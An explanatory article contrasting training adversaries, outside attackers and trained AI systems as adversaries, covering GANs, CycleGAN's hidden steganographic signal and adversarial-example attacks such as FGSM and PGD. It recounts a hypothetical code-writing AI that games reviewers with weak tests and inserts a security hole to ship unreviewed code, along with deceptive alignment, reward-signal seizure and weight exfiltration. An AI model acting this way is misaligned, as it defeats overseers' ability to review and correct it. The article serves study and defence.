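# Adversaries in machine learning: opponents built for training and the trained system as a threat

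## What "adversary" means in machine learning and in AI alignment

In machine learning, an adversary is a person, a program or an imagined force that does well when some other system does badly. Researchers often build one on purpose, hoping that a system trained against a good opponent will cope better with trouble later. AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and people in that field often use "adversary" to mean the trained system itself, if it came to act against the people who trained it. The two uses share a word and some mathematics, so a reader who knows only one can easily confuse them.

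### Models, losses and training

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. For example, a model could estimate a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by a single parameter, w. To train it, a developer needs examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on those examples. Suppose a 2-kilometre trip cost 6 euros and the loss is the squared error. With w at 1, the model estimates 2 euros, so the error is 4 and the loss is 16.

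Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter w changes. Here it is −16, so increasing w slightly reduces the loss. The training program moves w a short step in the direction that reduces the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, w goes from 1 to 2.6 and the loss falls from 16 to 0.64. One more step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. A large modern model has billions of parameters instead of one, but the principle is the same. The developer chooses the examples, the loss and the step size rather than the final parameter values, and so controls what the finished model does only indirectly.

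Reinforcement learning can train a system on tasks that have no list of right answers to learn from. The system takes actions in a real or simulated environment and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Training uses this number to adjust the system's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to attacks, divides a predictive model's life into a training stage, in which the model learns from data, and a deployment stage, in which it works on new data. Developers have considerable control over the training data. After deployment, inputs come from the outside world, including people who want the model to fail.

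### A game against the wind

Suppose that a developer has to choose a speed setting for a self-driving car on an exposed bridge. The payoffs, in arbitrary points, depend on the weather:

| | Calm | Gust |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 5 | 4 |
| Drive fast | 9 | 0 |

If gusts come one time in ten, fast driving earns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 points on average, and slow driving earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. Fast driving stays better on average until gusts come half the time. If the weather instead always turns out as badly as it can for whichever setting the developer picks, slow driving earns 4 and fast driving earns 0, so slow is better. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares average scores and the second compares worst cases. If gusts do come one time in ten, slow driving earns 3.2 fewer points per trip on average.

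The worst-case calculation treats the choice as a game with two players, the car and the wind. It is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss: when the car earns 4, the wind "earns" −4. It is also a minimax game, in which one party minimises a quantity that the other maximises. Machine learning researchers usually write such games in terms of loss:

minimise over θ [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, δ) ]

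Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the opponent's choice and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the most damage the opponent can do for a given setting of the parameters, and the outer minimum selects the setting for which that damage is smallest. The table has payoffs instead of losses, so the car looks for the largest of the smallest payoffs. In this table the order of moves does not matter, because slow driving is the best reply to a gust and a gust is the most damaging reply to slow driving. Many games have no pair of choices that are best replies to each other, and in those the order of moves can change the result.

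Much also depends on what the opponent may do. If the table had a column for a hurricane, in which both settings score 0, their worst cases would be the same and the calculation would give no reason to choose either one. Worst-case reasoning is useful only against an opponent with limits, which someone has to choose.

### Four things that go by the name

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this way of ranking decisions, from the late 1930s on, for situations with only one real decision maker. The second player, nature imagined as hostile, was a way of expressing pessimism. The hostile wind in the table has no aims, learns nothing, and exists only in the engineer's calculation.

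A program could take the wind's place, choosing the gusts in a simulator and scoring higher each time the car leaves the road. Such a program is a training adversary, an opponent that developers build or run to improve or test another system. Unlike the imagined wind, it does search for weaknesses, but only while the developers run it and only to raise the score they gave it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, so that if one copy slips in a subtle error, the other has a reason to expose it. The plan also relies on red teams, groups that attack a developer's defences on the developer's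 behalf. Since a real attacker may put in far more effort, the developer would give the red team a head start, such as full knowledge of how the defences work.

An outside attacker is what the red team imitates: a person or program, not under the developers' control, that tries to make a finished system fail. Security researchers describe such a party with a threat model, a statement of what it wants, knows and is able to do. Vassilev and colleagues sort the aims of attackers on predictive systems into three: to put the system out of service, to make it give wrong answers, and to extract private information from it. An attacker may be able to alter the inputs, or perhaps only to send queries and read the replies. Knowledge runs from "white-box" attacks, which assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box" attacks, which assume next to nothing. Few real attackers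 know everything. The white-box assumption is there mainly to test a system against the worst case, which is the reasoning of the payoff table with a person in the place of the wind. The harm need not be hypothetical either; the same guide cites altered images that led vision systems to take stop signs for speed limit signs. (Attackers can also strike earlier, by corrupting the data that a model learns from.)

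The trained system itself can also become an adversary, even if nobody set out to build an opponent or let one in. Shah and colleagues imagine developers training a system to write code. Human programmers review its work, and its reward depends on how many of its proposed changes go into use. The system learns to aim at getting changes accepted, which is close to writing good code but not the same. It writes mediocre tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Later the developers, pleased with the results, give it more permissions and watch it less. It then gets a change accepted that contains a security hole, and uses the hole to put out more code with no review. By this point it is in what the paper calls "an adversarial relationship with overseers".

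### The user as adversary and the AI as adversary

The same paper contains a figure that puts the outside attacker and the trained system next to each other. It sorts the risks of AI into four areas and names what drives each of them:

| Risk area | What happens | Driver named in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system do harm | "The user is an adversary" |
| Misalignment | The system does what it knows its developer did not intend | "The AI is an adversary" |
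| Mistakes | The system does harm unknowingly | "Real world is complex" |
| Structural risks | Harm comes out of many parties' interactions, with no single one at fault | "Incentives, culture, etc." |

Shah and colleagues divide the risks by who has bad intent because the defences differ. Against a hostile user, the developer tries to block access to dangerous capabilities by training the model to refuse, restricting who can use it and protecting its parameters from theft. Against a hostile model, the developer first tries to train it well enough that it is not hostile. In case that fails, the developer also limits the model's access and logs and monitors its actions, much as a company would with an employee it could not trust. For mistakes, where there is no adversary, they think ordinary safety engineering such as testing helps a great deal. These risks can overlap. For example, a misaligned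 system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its parameters out of the company.

The phrase "the AI is an adversary" is stronger than the definition behind it. Under this definition, a system "knows" that it is causing unintended harm if the reason for the harm lies somewhere in the system or its training, whether or not the system could put that reason into words. A lending model with a learned bias against minority applicants therefore counts as misaligned, as does an assistant that tells users their arguments are good because the users said they liked those arguments. Few people would call either an adversary in the ordinary sense. The paper's greatest concern is a much narrower case called deceptive alignment, a hypothesised state in which a misaligned system behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its own aims later.

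### The alignment claim and the security mindset

The alignment claim is that ordinary training can produce a capable system with aims its developers did not intend, and that such a system would have reason to resist being found out or corrected. A loss or a reward only approximates what developers want, so a system can score well by exploiting the difference, which researchers call specification gaming. Even where the scoring is right on every training example, several goals may fit those examples equally well but lead to different behaviour on new inputs. The system may then learn the wrong one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If a system has picked up a wrong goal in one of these ways, can plan, and can tell that its developers would object, hiding the goal would help it to achieve the goal. This requires neither malice nor a programmer who wrote the conflict in. It is unclear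 how likely this is. Shah and colleagues were least sure about the step in which a system acquires wrong goals that reach far into the future, and rated it anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible".

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a design could be made to fail, as well as how it could work. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, illustrated it with a toy ant farm that came with a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail the ants to. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier, a security specialist, was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, agreed but replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as floods or lightning strikes, while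 security people consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* adds that deliberate failures are harder to prevent because a force that selects for strange states of a system can search regions the designer never imagined, whereas accidents reach them only by luck.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an encyclopaedia-style article, applies a cryptographer's way of thinking to AI. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, whereas a cryptographer faces a minimax problem and needs a design that withstands every attack within the opponents' reach. Even a long run of failed attacks does not prove that the next will fail. The article argues that a developer of very capable AI faces something similar, because the system will search hard for whatever scores best by its own criterion, and the developer must foresee what that is. Its main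 example is AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Its designer, Marcus Hutter, pictured people steering the agent by controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would earn more reward by seizing control of the signal than by pleasing the people who sent it.

But the article does not treat the two problems as identical, since "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary". It relies first on building a system that does not want to do harm, with security measures as a precaution in case that fails. Cryptographers cannot design their attackers in this way. One commenter thought the article conflated two worries. Developers may train a system for some target X and be unhappy with what they get when the system achieves X in full, as with AIXI. Or they may train it for X and get a system that pursues something else, Y. The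 commenter accepted that both are real problems but doubted that the second resembles defending against an attacker. The reply was that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X, and that checking for this requires the kind of suspicion cryptographers use. People disagree about whether such comparisons helped machine learning researchers understand the alignment claim.

### What to ask of each adversary

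Adversaries differ in who plays the role, who wrote the adversary's objective, what it is allowed to do, when its role ends, and which party the developers deploy.

An adversary built for training can be a program that picks wind gusts in a driving simulator. The developers write its objective, and it can choose wind speeds only up to a set maximum. Its role ends with training, after which the developers deploy the car and can keep or delete the program. An outside attacker chooses its own objective and when to stop. The limits in the threat model are the defender's guess at what the attacker can do, and the attacker may exceed them.

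It is unclear who wrote the code-writing system's objective. The developers wrote a reward that counted accepted changes, and training turned it into a goal that none of them chose. The system's permissions determine what it may do, and the developers widened them because it seemed to be working well. Its role as adversary doesn't end at any stage of the process, and it is also the system that the developers deploy.

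## Generative adversarial networks: keeping the network that learned to fool the other

A generative model produces new examples that resemble the ones it learned from, such as photographs of people who don't exist. It is hard to write a loss for this task because "draw a face" has no single right answer, and nobody has a simple formula for how unlike a photograph an image looks. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by training a second neural network to judge the output of the first. (A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple calculations.) In this design, called a generative adversarial network or GAN, the judge is a training adversary, and developers usually discard it after training.

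### Two networks and one score

The first network, the generator G, takes a new list of random numbers z each time and turns it into an image G(z). The second network, the discriminator D, takes an image x and estimates the probability D(x) that it came from the training data and not from the generator.

Both networks learn from one quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = [average of log D(x) over real images] + [average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs]

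The logarithms are natural ones, so log 1 is 0 and the log of a number close to 0 is large and negative. V is therefore close to 0 when the discriminator outputs nearly 1 for real images and nearly 0 for generated ones, and it falls as the discriminator makes mistakes. A discriminator that always outputs one half gets log ½ + log ½ = −1.386. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it:

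minimise over G [ the maximum over D of V(D, G) ]

This has the same form as the game against the wind, with the generator in the car's place. The generator doesn't affect the first average, so it can lower V only by producing images for which the discriminator's output is higher, which is all that "fooling" the discriminator means.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters who want to spend fake money, and the discriminator to police who try to detect it. Competition improves both sides until nobody can tell the fakes from real notes. But the generator gets more help than a counterfeiter would. The training program calculates how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel of a fake were slightly lighter or darker, and uses the result to adjust the generator.

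Each round of training has two steps:

1. The program takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and moves the discriminator's parameters a short way in the direction that raises V.
2. It generates a fresh batch, leaves the discriminator as it is, and moves the generator's parameters a short way in the direction that lowers V.

Ideally, the program would finish training the discriminator before every change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues ruled this out because it would take far too much computation. With a limited set of images, the discriminator would also start to fit the quirks of that set. In their experiments, they alternated one training step for the discriminator with one for the generator.

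The generator never receives a real image. It learns about the data only through the discriminator, so it has little opportunity to copy training images directly (Goodfellow, 2016, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*).

Early in training, the fakes are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence. If it outputs 0.01 for a fake, the curve log(1 − D) is almost flat, so the generator gets very little gradient to learn from. The usual remedy is to train the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. At an output of 0.01, this makes the gradient 99 times as large, and the game still has the same resting point. But the two networks' losses no longer add up to zero, so this version, which works better in practice, is not strictly a minimax game.

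### What the discriminator measures

For any generator there is a best possible discriminator, and it has a simple formula. Take one particular image x. It turns up among real images with probability p_data(x) and among generated images with probability p_generator(x), so its contribution to V is

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_generator(x) · log(1 − D(x))

The slope of this expression, as D(x) changes, is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_generator(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting the slope to zero gives the output that makes V as large as possible:

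D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

The best discriminator measures how common an image is among real images relative to generated ones. Its output is one half when the image is equally common in both.

Putting D* back into the value function shows what the generator is up against:

maximum over D of V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. For any example, the comparison uses the log of the ratio of the distribution's probability to the average probability. This log is averaged over examples drawn from the distribution, and JSD is the mean of the two results. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a generator facing a discriminator that is always at its best can lower V only by matching the data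 more closely.

Suppose that there are only two possible images, a cat and a dog:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of generated images | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best discriminator output | 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.385 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 |

The generator produces too many cats, so a cat is more likely to be fake than real. The value is

V = 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 + 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 = −1.285

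If the generator moves to 70 per cent cats and the discriminator adjusts, V falls to −1.344. At 50 per cent, V reaches its minimum of −1.386, or −log 4. The discriminator then outputs one half for both animals, so successful training leaves it no better than chance at telling that generator's images from real ones.

The proof that training converges assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response every time and that training can change the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, training changes a network's parameters, so the guarantee does not carry over. In 2016, Goodfellow knew of no theoretical argument that such games should or should not converge.

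### Mode collapse

The cats and dogs example also shows what can go wrong. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.385 for cats and 0.714 for dogs, the generator minimizes V by producing only dogs. V drops to −1.899, well below the −1.386 that marks a perfect match, but the generator is now further from the data than when it started because it has stopped producing cats. Once the discriminator catches up, with outputs of 1 for cats and a third for dogs, V rises to −0.955. The generator can then minimize V by producing only cats, and the cycle repeats.

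When a generator produces only one image or a narrow range of images, researchers call it mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples. In practice, training changes the generator in small steps, so it rarely collapses to a single image. Partial collapse is common, though. Goodfellow described generators that kept reusing the same colours and textures or produced several views of one dog. He also showed an experiment on artificial data with several clusters, in which the generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another as the discriminator learned to reject it.

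Goodfellow's explanation was the order of moves. If the generator commits first and the discriminator then responds, the generator does best by matching the data. If the discriminator commits first, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Training alternates short steps between the two networks, which amounts to neither order. Developers hope that it will work as if the generator had committed first, but Goodfellow thought that it often works the other way.

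Each picture of a dog that a generator produces may be convincing even when the pictures are too alike as a set. Learning to fool the discriminator leads the generator to match the data only while the discriminator keeps up with it. One remedy lets the discriminator compare an image with a whole batch, so it can detect images that are too similar. Another, the "unrolled" GAN, calculates how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps and takes this into account when updating the generator.

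### Why the deceiver was not a threat

Goodfellow and colleagues called the discriminator, which learns to detect fakes, the "adversary". They wanted the generator, which learns to fool it. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the standard way to use a finished GAN as drawing images from the generator without involving the discriminator, so developers discard the discriminator after training.

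Some methods keep the discriminator. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) uses it after training to filter out poor images. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and Radford noted in *Adversarial Training*, the announcement of a 2016 workshop, that what discriminators learn about images is also useful for classifying them when few examples have labels. The value function used in generative adversarial networks does not determine which network is kept, since an older method called noise-contrastive estimation uses the same function but keeps the discriminator. Its generator is a fixed source of noise, and the useful model is inside the discriminator.

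GAN developers train a generator to deceive another network and then deploy the generator. This did not alarm its designers. The main disadvantages that Goodfellow and colleagues listed were that the generator gives no explicit formula for its probabilities and that the two networks have to stay synchronized during training. Their lack of concern is understandable. They wrote the generator's objective, and they wanted images that pass for real. The generator can only turn random numbers into images, so it has no means of acting on anything else. The network it deceives belongs to the same people, who know which images are fake.

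It is debatable whether "adversary" is the right word. Salehi, Chalechale and Taghizadeh (2020), in their overview of the field, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, attributed the name to the constant conflict between the two networks. Goodfellow wrote that the term fits because game theory is a natural way to analyse GANs, but that the networks could equally be seen as cooperating, since the discriminator estimates a ratio and shares it freely with the generator. On this view the discriminator is "more like a teacher" than an adversary. He added that the cooperative view had not so far changed the mathematics.

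Researchers worried about what people might do with the fakes. In December 2017, the machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS hosted a workshop on deception. Its announcement, *Machine Deception*, covered machines deceiving machines, people deceiving machines and machines deceiving people, and listed GANs in the last category as a tool people use to fake audio or video. Quartz's *AI researchers are trying to combat how AI can be used* (2017) reported that nobody in the field knew of a malicious use outside the laboratory, but that the organisers expected a public debate over faked media. In both accounts, the danger from GANs came from the person using the generator.

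### The signal in CycleGAN's maps

One paper at that workshop described a CycleGAN generator that did something its designers had not asked for. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN to turn one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras, summer into winter, or aerial photographs into street maps. For the last of these, it needs only a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, with no matched pairs.

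A discriminator can check that the output looks like a map, but it would pass a convincing map of Rome generated from a photograph of Paris. Zhu and colleagues also found that training with only an adversarial loss often ended in mode collapse, with every photograph producing the same map. They therefore trained two generators together, F from photographs to maps and G from maps to photographs, each with its own discriminator. A photograph that goes through F and then G should come back as it was, and so should a map that goes through G and then F. They compared this to translating a sentence from English into French and back. The "cycle-consistency" loss adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the original and the returned picture, and they gave it ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

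Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They then gave it a photograph from outside the training set. F turned the photograph into a map, and G rebuilt the photograph almost perfectly from the map alone. This was suspicious because the photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, and G restored every dot even though the roof was plain grey on the map. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of picture.

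When they boosted the contrast of the map, faint variation appeared in the areas that had looked blank. To test whether G used this variation, they added random noise to the maps and measured how much the returned photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the photographs nearly as much as any amount of noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, although it altered the broad shapes that a person would read as the map. G evidently got most of its information from a faint, fine-grained pattern and not from the streets and buildings.

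The pattern was also fairly systematic. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a field at two different spots and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G returned a photograph with both trees. When they added one of these changes to a map of somewhere else, a tree did not necessarily appear, so the code depended on the map it was added to.

Chu and colleagues traced the behaviour to the requirement that G recover the original photograph from F's map. No network could do this from an ordinary map, because many photographs with different roof colours and tree positions fit the same map. But the loss measured only whether the pixels were recovered, so training could reduce it by having F write the missing details into the map, faintly enough for the map still to look real, and having G read them. Both networks changed to make this work. As training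 went on, smaller and smaller alterations to a map could make G produce a chosen photograph. The researchers described this as G cooperating in an attack on itself.

### Was it cheating?

Chu and colleagues put quotation marks around "cheat" when they described what the model learns to do, but the press was less careful. UnHerd (2019) quoted a headline from the technology site TechCrunch about a "clever AI" that hid data from its creator, and a similar one from the *Daily Mail*. The UnHerd article argued that this was the result of mindless trial and error, not cunning, and that if a machine exploits a loophole in its instructions, the fault is entirely ours.

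The experiment doesn't support the headlines. Neither loss refers to people or to what they can see. The pattern had to be faint because the discriminator would otherwise have learned to reject the maps, and people happened not to notice it either. Showing intent would take further evidence, such as a network that hid more when somebody was checking. Chu and colleagues didn't test for that, and it's hard to see how they could have, since the network receives only a picture.

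Gradient descent moved both networks towards the hidden code step by step, because each step reduced the loss. "Trial and error" isn't quite the right description of this either, since the system did not produce many random solutions and discard the failures. TechCrunch's own explanation, which UnHerd quoted with approval, was that the machine was not smart enough to do the real job and so found a way round it, but the real job was impossible. Training would have pushed a more capable network just as strongly to hide the details, and that network might have hidden them better.

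This weakens one of the reasons for not worrying about a generator. Zhu and colleagues wrote CycleGAN's objective, including the weight of ten, yet the generator still learned to meet it in a way that they had not intended and that nobody could see by looking at the maps. This is specification gaming, but it involved nothing like the long-term planning that deceptive alignment would require. The system was still limited in other ways. It could only produce pictures, and saving the file in a common format erased the message.

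Chu and colleagues warned that an outside attacker could exploit G's sensitivity to make it produce any picture the attacker liked. They suggested giving the maps a spare channel to hold the extra details, and thought that blocking the hidden code might force the networks to learn more meaningful translations. Chu and Zhmoginov (2017) presented the result at the *Machine Deception* workshop, where it fitted the organisers' list awkwardly because the maps misled people about what they contained without anyone intending it.

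### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Most image generation has since moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, without an opponent. GANs are still used in narrower roles. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) surveys and benchmarks them for cases where training images are scarce, and *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) uses CycleGAN, with its cycle-consistency loss, where matched pairs are missing.

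The discriminator is also used beyond images. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) addresses how to sample from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. It draws samples from a simpler distribution and trains a discriminator, in alternation as in a GAN, to estimate the ratio between the two distributions. The method keeps the discriminator and uses its estimate to decide which samples to accept.

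## Adversarial training of classifiers: a simulated attacker that stands for a real one

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Developers sometimes use adversarial training, in which they train a classifier alongside a program that searches for inputs it gets wrong, then add those inputs to the training data. They keep the classifier, which has learned to resist such inputs, whereas GAN developers keep the network that learned to fool its opponent. The search can make the classifier better at its ordinary job and can also prepare it for outside attackers, who would run much the same search.

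### Pictures that networks get wrong

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give a label of their choice. They made a well-known image network label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" with changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

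Random changes were much less effective than changes chosen to mislead the network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made a network get every digit wrong. Random noise about 16 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

Pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others too. Changes designed for one digit network made a smaller network misclassify 20.3 per cent of the digits, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Some altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different images. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a substitute network without access to the real target.

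Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data and kept replacing them with new ones. The resulting network misclassified fewer than 1.2 per cent of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6 per cent for a similar network trained with a standard technique. At this stage the opponent was a training tool, but each search for an adversarial example was slow, which made larger experiments difficult.

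### A thousand small changes

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simple explanation for these examples and a much faster way to find them. The explanation is easiest to follow with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a score above zero means "cat". An attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds 0.01 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A picture of a dog that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6, so the model labels it a cat.

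In general, the score shifts by

ε × m × n

where ε is the largest change allowed to any input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A picture with 100 times as many inputs would shift by 100 times as much, even though no single input changed by more than before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example they would typically shift the score by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03, which is why noise does so little damage.

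A neural network doesn't have one weight per pixel, but a program can calculate a gradient for each pixel, as in GAN training. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The attack changes the input in a single step and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

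The calculation is exact for a linear model, but it may not explain why deep networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around a picture, and found that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack works well in practice even if the explanation is incomplete.

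### One search, two uses

Because the new attack took so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. Half of their training loss came from the original pictures and half from altered versions, which the program recalculated as the network changed. The error rate on ordinary test digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. A larger network, which had done worse than the smaller one without adversarial training, averaged 0.78 per cent with it. The training also gave some defence against the attack, reducing the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

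They also trained networks on digits altered with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. To resist the attack, a network had to be trained on pictures altered to exploit its weaknesses rather than at random.

But the network had trained on the same one-step attack that produced the 17.9 per cent error rate. An attacker who searched for longer might cause more errors.

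### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the protection they wanted and worked back to the training method. They wrote the problem as

minimise over θ [ the average over (x, y) of the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the picture and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. As before, θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss. The researchers traced this form back to Wald. It is the same as the game against the wind, except that each picture has its own gust. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

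Each round of training has an inner attack and an outer training step:

1. The program starts from a random change within S. It moves every pixel value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats, for seven steps in all. If a value that was originally 100 would go to 109, the program puts it back to 108, the edge of the allowed range.
2. The program treats the altered pictures, with their original correct labels, as training examples. It moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on them.

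This inner attack is called projected gradient descent, and "projected" means that values outside the limits are moved back inside them. Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which it is valid to find the worst change first and then adjust the parameters as if that change were fixed. These networks don't strictly meet those conditions, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the experiments.

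Unlike a GAN's discriminator, this attacker has no parameters to train. It starts over on each picture and can get close to the worst change in a few steps. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different changes with nearly the same loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out a few rare, more damaging changes.

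Their best results in 2017 were:

| | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

An early edition of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of defence, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 94.78 per cent accuracy without attack and 0.00 per cent under attack, so 45.8 per cent was a large improvement.

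The results depended heavily on the strength of the inner attack, and also on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against the one-step method with large changes to the pictures, it learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that method produces but had no resistance to the longer search. A very small network trained against the strong attack gave the same answer for every picture.

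### What the guarantee covers

If the loss on a picture were close to zero for every allowed change, none of those changes could make the model misclassify it. Mądry and colleagues called this a guarantee, which is attractive because it doesn't depend on the attacker's method. Their CIFAR-10 model was far from meeting the condition, since it still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures.

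The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside S. A sticker on a stop sign alters a few pixels by a large amount, so a limit of 8 levels per pixel excludes it. The MNIST model, trained for changes of up to 0.3, became much less accurate when changes slightly exceeded that size. The 0.3 limit was someone's choice, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

S can also include too much. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10 per cent of attacked pictures no longer matched their original labels. For example, people disagreed that one altered picture of a horse still showed a horse. A classifier counted as wrong on such a picture may be giving a sensible answer.

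Even inside S, the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the inner search. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 56.1 per cent accurate under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Their RobustBench entry later scored 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Any such figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect search.

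Some defences look strong because they hinder the attacker's search for a damaging change. If a model's output doesn't change when a pixel changes slightly, the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even if a nearby input would fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on effects that disrupt the gradient. New attacks designed around these effects could get past those defences.

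### Robust accuracy on images in 2026

Progress since 2017 has been real but slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust model on each of three benchmarks scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
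|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All three robust models combine adversarial training with a filter added later. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes the filter as blocking small variations in a network's internal signals around their average values. When Bunzel wrote in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

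Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same design, using published figures for the ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures, by an average of about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy. A developer therefore can't count on getting both robustness and accuracy on unaltered pictures, and any loss of accuracy is present even when nobody is attacking.

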